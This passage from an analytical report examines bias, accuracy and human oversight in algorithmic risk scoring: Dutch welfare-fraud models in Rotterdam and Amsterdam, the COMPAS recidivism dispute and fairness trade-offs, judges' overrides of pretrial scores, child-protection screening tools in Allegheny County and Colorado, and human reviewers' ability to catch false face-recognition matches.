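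The evidence on accuracy is clearer. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better at finding violations than random selection, and 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken some rule. If "50% better" refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, the model's precision was about 32%, so about 680 of every 1,000 people investigated would have done nothing wrong, compared with 790 under random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the gain was too small to justify directing so many needless investigations at mothers and people with weak Dutch.

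Rotterdam accepted the broad findings. The Pulitzer Center reported that the city had changed the model's variables four times without removing the bias, and that it paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors warned of biased results and found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The journalists published their investigation two years after the pause, so some later accounts are wrong to say that it stopped the model.

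### Learning from past investigations

The Rotterdam model learned from the records of 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, more than twice the share in the random sample. The city had investigated some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some because it was checking a whole category, such as all men in one postcode area. The records therefore reflected how officials had looked for fraud as well as who had committed it.

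The way officials choose whom to investigate can bias a model. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 recipients in each of two groups have broken the rules. Officials investigate 1,000 people from group A at random and find 100 violations. They investigate 1,000 people from group B after tips from neighbours, which are right 40% of the time, and find 400. A model trained on these files would rate people in group B as four times as likely to break the rules, though the true rates are equal.

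Now suppose the city follows the model and investigates another 1,000 people each year, all from group B and without tips. Only 600 violators remain among the 9,000 unchecked people in that group, so the city finds about 67 a year. The same number of random investigations in group A would find about 100. But the records for group B still show 467 violations in 2,000 investigations, or 23%, compared with 10% for group A, so the model keeps recommending group B. If nobody's circumstances changed, this would continue for nine years, until the city had investigated everyone in group B, and during that time none of the 900 violators left in group A would appear in the data.

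Regular random checks are the obvious remedy because they show how common violations are among people nobody suspects. Rotterdam carried out some random checks, but it mixed the results with those from tips and category checks when it trained the model. It should have given the random cases more weight, or at least tested the model on them separately. The finance ministry's analysis of the tax authority's model also recommended random samples and control groups.

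Some groups hardly appeared in Rotterdam's data. It included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched the city's welfare population. Age was nevertheless the most important trait in the model, and being young raised a person's score.

The labels were also flawed, because Rotterdam recorded both honest mistakes and deliberate cheating as fraud. The city said that many violations occurred because recipients did not understand the reporting rules. A model trained on such records may learn to flag people who struggle with Dutch forms as likely fraudsters.

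### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began work on a model called Smart Check in 2019. The city had previously used the Fraud Scorecard, a crude points system that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and sex as risk factors. The scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020, but some municipalities kept using the same calculation in other software, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*.

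Caseworkers in Amsterdam reviewed each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. Smart Check was meant to take over that first step, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Investigators would still decide what to do about each flag.

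Amsterdam's design avoided several of Rotterdam's mistakes. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, while Rotterdam's model used 315. It left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model that lets people trace scores back to individual characteristics. It also consulted outside experts, published details of the system, and gave journalists several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the journalists' audit.

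Smart Check still learned from some 3,400 past investigations, so the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. Among applicants who did not warrant an investigation, the false positive rates were 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, even though the model was not given information about nationality.

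The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists gave some past cases in its training data more weight and others less. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom did. Counting each of the 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 non-Western ones as 0.83 brings both totals to about 50. The people who did not deserve investigation are weighted the opposite way, with each Western case counted as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. Both groups then have the same rate of deserved investigations in the weighted data, which makes the model less likely to use characteristics that correlate with nationality.

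Whether reweighting makes the model more accurate depends on why the original rates differed. If officials had been quicker to find fault with migrants, reweighting removes their prejudice from the data. If the groups really made errors at different rates, reweighting hides a real difference to spread false flags more equally. Amsterdam considered the burden of false flags most important, because an unjustified investigation can be distressing.

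On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of false flags. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not checked for bias against parents. Lighthouse found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, and so had the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, because different definitions of fairness conflict when groups have different base rates.

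### The live trial

Between June and August 2023, Amsterdam ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, which matched the caseworkers' biases.

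The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 suited the training data but was too low for the population it was used on. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse thought that raising the threshold would have solved this problem.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed, though chance may have played a part because the trial was small. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The actual percentages could have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation. It is also unclear how the city compared the model with its staff. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications,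 but Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would leave only their earlier results for comparison.

Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But he could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, and by then its flags had real consequences. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

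The system's critics felt vindicated. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had told the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said that officials had followed every recommendation for responsible AI and "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned that balancing errors between migrants and others would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. He would have preferred an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

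Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again, and that starting with such a complicated system had perhaps been unfortunate. Loek Berkers, one of the project's data scientists, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers who had shown bias in the city's own test. De Zwart's objection about smaller and smaller groups also applies to caseworkers, whose judgements are harder to test and correct than a model's.

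Berkers is right that people should be scrutinized as well as software, but Smart Check offered almost no gain in accuracy to justify its risks. If it had found many more errors with fewer investigations, another year of work on its bias might have been justified. Stopping the live trial was therefore sensible, though the city could have kept testing the model on old applications without putting anyone at risk. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in that process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

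## Risk scores in American courts and child protection

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and some child-protection agencies use them when deciding which families to investigate. In 2016 a dispute broke out over COMPAS, a score used in courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white ones, although flagged defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. Officials often override risk scores. Most judges seem to do this badly, but child-protection workers have done better, probably because they know things about a family that the score leaves out.

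### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial product of Northpointe, a company now called equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail filled in a COMPAS questionnaire, and the county used the resulting scores mainly to decide whether to release them before trial. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its journalists matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffending if they were booked into jail for a new offence within two years, and they treated any medium or high score as a flag. Their main comparison covered 7,214 defendants, most of them Black or white:

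| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score did not flag, or 100% minus the true positive rate. Both kinds of error worked against Black defendants. COMPAS flagged nearly half of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, and it gave a low score to nearly half of the white defendants who did. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates grew to three to one.

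In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that its scores are racially biased. Its main argument is that the scores have similar precision for both races, meaning that flagged Black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate. A judge could therefore interpret a flag the same way for either group. ProPublica's own figures also show similar rates, with flagged Black defendants reoffending slightly more often.

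Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, and so kept too many reoffenders in its data. This mistake inflates the base rates and the precision, so COMPAS flags were wrong more often than the table suggests, for both races. It does not affect the false positive and false negative rates, because those are calculated separately for people who did and did not reoffend.

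Northpointe's defence also works better for race than for sex. Among people rated high risk, 61% of men reoffended within two years but only 48% of women, so the same rating overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same errors by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, or 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of all the Black defendants it flagged. It wrongly flagged 349 white defendants, or 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and 41% of all the white defendants it flagged.

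Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved using only the definitions that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ. Suppose a score has a true positive rate of 60% and a precision of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

- In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 must be 60% of all flags, so there are 500 flags, and 200 are false. The false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.
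- In the second group, 400 people reoffend, and the score flags 240 of them. There are 400 flags, and 160 are false. The false positive rate is 160 out of 600, or about 27%.

The general formula, where p is the base rate, is:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

If precision and the true positive rate are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate of reoffending has the higher false positive rate. In the COMPAS data, the difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS, with one threshold for everybody, also caught a larger share of the Black reoffenders. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants offset only part of this.

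Each way of equalising the false positive rates has a drawback. One is to flag fewer Black defendants while keeping precision the same as for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that the score would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Another is to use a different threshold for each race and let precision differ. If COMPAS had had the same false positive and false negative rates for Black defendants as for white ones, its precision would have been about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Judges would then have had a reason to take a flag on a Black defendant more seriously than one on a white defendant, which critics of the score did not want.

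Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions. The first is that, in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

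If the first condition holds, the average score in each group equals its base rate, say 0.5 and 0.4. Let a be the average score of reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else. Then 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5 and 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.4. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so every reoffender must score 100% and everyone else 0%. The theorem applies to any method of assigning risks, including a judge's intuition, so abolishing the software would not remove the conflict.

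More accurate predictions narrow the gap between the groups' false positive rates. If precision and the true positive rate in the example were 90% instead of 60%, the false positive rates would be 10% and 6.7%. The first group's rate would still be one and a half times the second's, but the gap would shrink from 13 percentage points to about three. COMPAS was much less accurate than that. Given two defendants, it ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

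The consequences of a flag also matter. Chouldechova showed that if every flag brings a longer sentence, the average extra punishment for people who would not have reoffended is proportional to their group's false positive rate. If each flag added 100 days in jail, the COMPAS figures imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of 45 extra days, compared with 23 for white defendants who did not reoffend. The same gap would matter far less if a flag brought an offer of help instead.

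Equal precision across groups is a reasonable minimum for a score that judges read, but it gives little information about who is harmed by the score's mistakes. ProPublica was right to report the unequal burden, but its figures do not show that Northpointe built the score badly, because a well-made score would have produced a similar gap given the same base rates.

### What the base rates measure

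All of this assumes that the base rates of 51% and 39% are accurate. They count only people whom the authorities caught, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015.

Suppose that 60% of each group reoffended, but police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The measured base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. A score that predicted arrests accurately would then make the groups appear to reoffend at different rates when they did not. Heavier policing would also give people in the first group more previous arrests, which tend to raise their scores.

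Nobody can tell from the COMPAS data how much of the gap arose this way. Equal precision has the same weakness as the other measures, because it means that flags predicted arrest equally reliably. The records used to train the Dutch fraud models had a similar problem.

### An experiment with people who were not judges

The effect of a court risk score depends on how people use it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this with 554 people recruited online in June 2018. They built a risk score from the records of 47,141 American felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. The score used age, type of offence, and previous arrests, convictions and failures to appear in court, and it was about as accurate as the scores that courts use.

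Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each was to be arrested or miss a court date if released. Green and Chen randomly chose which participants also saw the risk score. They paid participants by the formula 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed a court date and 0 otherwise. A participant who predicted a 30% risk for a defendant who did neither earned 0.91 of the maximum for that answer.

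| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate, at a 50% threshold | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 24% of those who saw the score were more accurate than it, and 64% were less accurate. Participants who said they followed it completely were the most accurate, and those who said they ignored it were the least accurate. Participants could not tell how good the score was in the cases they saw, and those who were more confident in their own predictions did worse.

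People in the experiment also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. They set their estimate above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones, and below it for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of white ones. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced predictions about Black defendants 26% more strongly than predictions about white ones. The absolute difference was small, however, as the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones.

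After accounting for other details, Green and Chen found that race itself did not explain why participants departed from the score. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more previous arrests and convictions, which the score had already counted. Black defendants had more of these on average, so counting them twice hurt Black defendants more. A judge trying to be fair could easily make the same mistake.

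The experiment was well designed, but participants had little chance of improving on the score by overriding it. The profiles contained the five facts behind the score plus the defendant's race and sex, so participants had almost nothing useful to add. They were also untrained and took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a judge has years of experience and can hear from lawyers and the defendant. The results are a good guide to what happens when reviewers have no more useful information than the software uses. Green has since used such findings to criticise laws that rely on human oversight.

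### What judges did

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision since 2011. According to an earlier study that Green and Chen summarise, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. The share of defendants released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Judges must have rejected at least 61% of the recommendations to release, a minimum that assumes every defendant released this way had been recommended for it.

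These overrides harmed Black defendants more. Alex Albright's 2019 working paper on Kentucky found that the racial gap widened after the reform, for two reasons that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises. Judges more often overrode a low or moderate score when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more.

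Differences in release rates between counties can produce a racial gap even if every judge treats both races alike. Suppose judges release 60% of defendants in a county with 9,000 white defendants and 1,000 Black ones, and 40% in a county with 5,000 of each. Across the two counties, they release 53% of white defendants and 43% of Black defendants. This may be why the earlier study found no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky while Albright found that they grew, since the result depends on whether the analysis includes differences between counties.

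Determining whether judges were wrong to override a recommendation requires knowing what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. A high override rate therefore does not prove that judges were wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem by using bail cases assigned to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see comparable defendants, so the lenient judges' decisions help researchers estimate what the people detained by strict judges would have done.

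They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking details. This is the best evidence on overrides in court, and it suggests that the typical judge should override the algorithm less often. But a ban on all overrides would also stop the judges who do better than the algorithm from correcting it.

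Judges sometimes override risk scores deliberately. In their 2024 paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in Virginia's felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

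Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A score that predicts reoffending leaves out blame, so leniency to the young counts as an error when it is measured by predicted crime. Age can also weigh heavily in such a score. In Broward County, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to receive a medium or high COMPAS score, after ProPublica adjusted for previous crimes and other factors. The Virginia overrides therefore helped young defendants and probably reduced public safety somewhat. Accuracy figures cannot show whether that was a good trade, because that is a question about punishment.

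*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen set of cases. Seeing it made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There was tentative evidence that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, and it had little effect on racial differences.

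Random assignment makes this a fairer test than a comparison of years before and after a reform. But the trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that the score did not make that judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. This seems to contradict what Angelova and colleagues found, but the trial may have evaluated one of the better judges.

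### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection workers answer calls reporting possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county data such as earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment. In its first version, one model predicted whether a child would be taken into foster care within two years, and another predicted whether somebody would report the child again. Workers saw a single score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gave to any child in the family.

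The procedure protects against automation bias better than most in this field. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how a caseworker gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then sees both the recommendation and the score, and decides. German asylum officials, by contrast, receive the dialect report before they interview the applicant. Staff have less discretion at the top of the scale, where a foster-care score of 18 or more makes an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor approves an exception.

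A fault in the tool allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how workers handled wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros in place of real information, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports about families from before and after the tool's launch, and excluded reports that workers had no choice about.

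Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among families with a correct score in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers did not follow the displayed scores blindly either. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers were right to worry. Even when the fault had lowered a very high foster-care score by more than 12 points, workers were as likely to investigate as if they had seen the correct score.

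Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. Except at the top of the range, they investigated overrated families about as often as families whose scores were correct. At the top, they investigated 66% of all families shown as mandatory investigations and 57% of those given that label by mistake, so human review stopped 43% of these false flags. Some of the wrongly labelled families who were investigated would have been investigated without the tool. An agency worried about missing a child in danger will probably accept this imbalance, but it gives less protection to families flagged by mistake.

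Workers did not necessarily spot the fault. They could hear the caller and look up the correct records themselves, so they may have reached a sensible view of the family without suspecting the score. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and some differed only because information about a family had changed by the time of the recalculation. "Wrong" here means different from what the model should have produced, and that score could itself be mistaken about the child.

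De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and that newer staff, who have always worked with a score, might do worse. The researchers also wondered whether showing the reasons for each score would have helped. Workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

### Race and the Allegheny tool

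Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions over roughly the first two years with what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide, assuming that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. In their original paper, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it.

The county responded within weeks by questioning the data. Its staff told the researchers in April 2022 that some identification numbers in their files were faulty and that the county used a different method to exclude families with open cases. It then sent corrected files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the whole analysis two days later:

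| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still holds. But the first two rows are almost the same, so the tool barely changed the racial gap in practice. Workers "reduced" the disparity in the sense that they did not adopt the tool's larger one. The county has always said that it never lets the tool decide by itself, so the third row describes a policy that nobody has used. Some critics fear that a future budget cut could lead to it.

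The third row also assumes far more investigations, covering 58% of all the children, which the county might not be able to afford. But a stricter cut-off would not have closed the gap. The tool marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for mandatory investigation, a ratio of 1.6. Workers using the tool were about 1.2 times as likely to investigate a Black child as a white one.

Interviews suggest that workers reached different decisions because they weighed the caller's allegation against the family's history and discounted old records that seemed irrelevant. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by the research team, one worker says that a prison term ten years ago has no bearing on a family today. If Black parents are more likely to have such records, ignoring old ones will narrow the racial gap even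 if workers don't consider race.

As with COMPAS, whether a narrower gap is fairer depends on the base rate, here the share of children in each group who were in danger. Cheng and colleagues accept that greater need in one group could justify more investigations. Accuracy figures do not settle the question. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers for 46.5%, but with the corrected data the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues sensibly gave up on saying which was more accurate. An investigation can itself change whether a child goes into foster care, and workers were often trying to judge whether a child was safe now, which is not what the models predict.

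The county was more open than most agencies in this report. It disclosed the fault in the scores, gave outsiders its data and let researchers watch its staff. It also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford researchers, who found that the tool had improved accuracy for children who were investigated but had possibly reduced it slightly for those who were not. A second version of the tool, used from November 2018, dropped public assistance records, which critics thought penalised poverty, and added birth records.

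### Newer evidence from Colorado

The Allegheny studies are retrospective, so a randomised trial of a similar tool is valuable. Grimon and Mills ran one with another county's child-protection agency, where teams of about five people meet each morning to go through new reports. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted likelihood of removal into foster care. The sample was 4,681, and teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

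Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. Hospital admissions are a much better outcome measure than those used in most studies of risk scores, because hospitals recorded them independently of the agency and of whether caseworkers believed the score.

The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and left more time to consider what had changed recently. A sudden change can be a good reason to visit a family even if another family, with a longer record and a higher score, has had no recent change.

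Grimon and Mills also estimated that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, both in protecting children and in avoiding unnecessary investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. This estimate is less certain because it relies on modelling, as the law did not allow a test group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Teams with the tool investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores, and harm did not detectably increase. However, the sample included fewer than 200 Black children, or 4% of the total.

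*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for a sister tool in Douglas County, Colorado. The researchers analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. Workers took notice of very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they tended to explain it away by saying it gave too much weight to the past or missed the context. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score.

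These results conflict less than they appear to. Workers in the hospital trial also did not simply follow the score, and a tool may direct attention to the right part of a file without visibly changing anyone's mind. A sample of 207 reports is also too small to detect an effect on injuries. But a team that explained away every unwelcome score would leave the same kind of transcript as a team that overrode scores for good reasons, and researchers would need the children's later records to distinguish the two.

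## How well human reviewers catch false face matches

People who review face matches often have only two photographs to compare, whereas child-protection workers can question the person who reported a family. In experiments, untrained people reject most false matches, but they also reject many correct ones. They do worse when they can see the software's wrong answer or have to search a list of lookalikes. Specialist examiners do better, although years of experience alone don't seem to help.

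### The 801-reviewer experiment

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could catch mistakes made by four commercial face recognition algorithms. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the research.

The researchers had each algorithm compare 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people with one another. They sorted the high-scoring pairs of strangers into three levels by the strictest threshold each pair passed, then took the three highest-scoring pairs from each level for each algorithm. They also added the three lowest-scoring true matches per algorithm that still passed the strictest threshold, so both the false and the true matches were hard cases.

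The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine false and three true, on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

| Level | Share of stranger pairs that score this high | False matches accepted | False matches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
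| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 90% |
| Strictest | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% |

Reviewers recognised only 67% of the true matches. In the results reported by Edakoth and colleagues, detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest level, which means the error rate more than doubled. In their discussion, they incorrectly write that detection itself "dropped by more than half".

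The test had many participants but few faces. Some pairs appeared in more than one version of the test, so the 21% comes from nine pairs of strangers and the 67% from six true pairs. A different set of lookalikes could have given noticeably different figures.

The comparison between algorithms also uses too few pairs, only three for each algorithm. At the strictest level, the published results imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues sensibly suggest that buyers consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but these results are not enough to choose a product on.

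### Why stricter software leaves harder errors

The researchers measured reviewers' ability with a quantity called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). Every pair of photographs gives a reviewer some impression of likeness. Two pictures of one person usually give a stronger impression than pictures of two people, but the ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

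d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. At the strictest level, 67% becomes 0.44 and 21% becomes −0.81, which gives a d′ of about 1.25, compared with 1.81 at the loosest level. A reviewer who only guessed would have a d′ of zero. On the usual assumptions, a reviewer shown one true and one false pair would find the true pair more alike about 90% of the time at the loosest level and 81% at the strictest.

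Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a reviewer can tell faces apart, regardless of how cautious they are. A reviewer who answers "different" every time accepts no false matches but has shown no skill at comparing faces. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that d′ comes from, measures caution separately as the "criterion", which is how alike two faces must look before the reviewer says "same".

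Sensitivity falls at stricter settings because a high threshold removes strangers who look only somewhat alike and leaves the closest lookalikes. People and software partly agree on how alike faces look. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of about 0.5 between human ratings and software scores for pictures of the same person. People will therefore often be fooled by faces that software wrongly matches.

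Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings increase the risk where an organisation relies on human review. Reviewers are more likely to accept each false match that passes a strict threshold, but far fewer pass, so reviewers accept fewer in total. If one in 1,000 pairs of strangers passes the threshold, a million comparisons produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept about 88 of them. If one in 100,000 passes, there are ten false matches, and reviewers would accept two or three.

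### What review does to 1,000 matches

Suppose software returns 1,000 matches, of which 100 are false, and the reviewers perform as they did at the strictest level. They accept 21 of the false matches and 603 of the 900 true ones. Precision rises from 90% to about 97%, but the reviewers reject 297 true matches.

That loss may be acceptable at a passport gate, where a wrongly rejected traveller can show an official more documents, but a police force might lose its only lead. The figure of 297 is probably too high for ordinary work because the test used unusually difficult true matches and counted unsure answers as rejections.

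Review raises precision much less when most of the matches are false, which may be closer to the situation in British police searches. If 900 of the 1,000 were false, the same reviewers would accept 189 false matches and 67 true ones, so precision would rise from 10% to only 26%. In both cases, a reviewer's approval roughly triples the odds that a match is correct.

A second reviewer would help if the two reviewers made independent mistakes. In the original example, requiring both to confirm a match would leave about four false matches and 404 true ones. In practice more false matches would remain, because both reviewers would see the same lookalikes.

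### How real reviews differ

The photographs in the experiment were clear, frontal and evenly lit, and reviewers had no time limit. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) notes that people commonly have error rates of 10% to 20% even in ideal conditions, and do worse with poor or old images and under time pressure.

Reviewers also compared one pair at a time, chosen from a collection of 2,087 people. The most similar strangers in a collection that small will usually be less alike than the most similar among the 19 million images in Britain's police database. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on false matches that pass even stricter thresholds, but their collection was too small to provide them.

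Three-quarters of the pairs in the test showed different people, which may have made reviewers suspicious. Officials who check matches from an accurate system see mostly true ones. In an earlier experiment that Mueller and colleagues describe, people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half when only 10% were. Officials who rarely see false matches may therefore miss a larger share of them.

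Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithm's result from the reviewers to measure their unaided judgement, but in practice a reviewer generally knows that the software has found a match.

### When reviewers see the verdict

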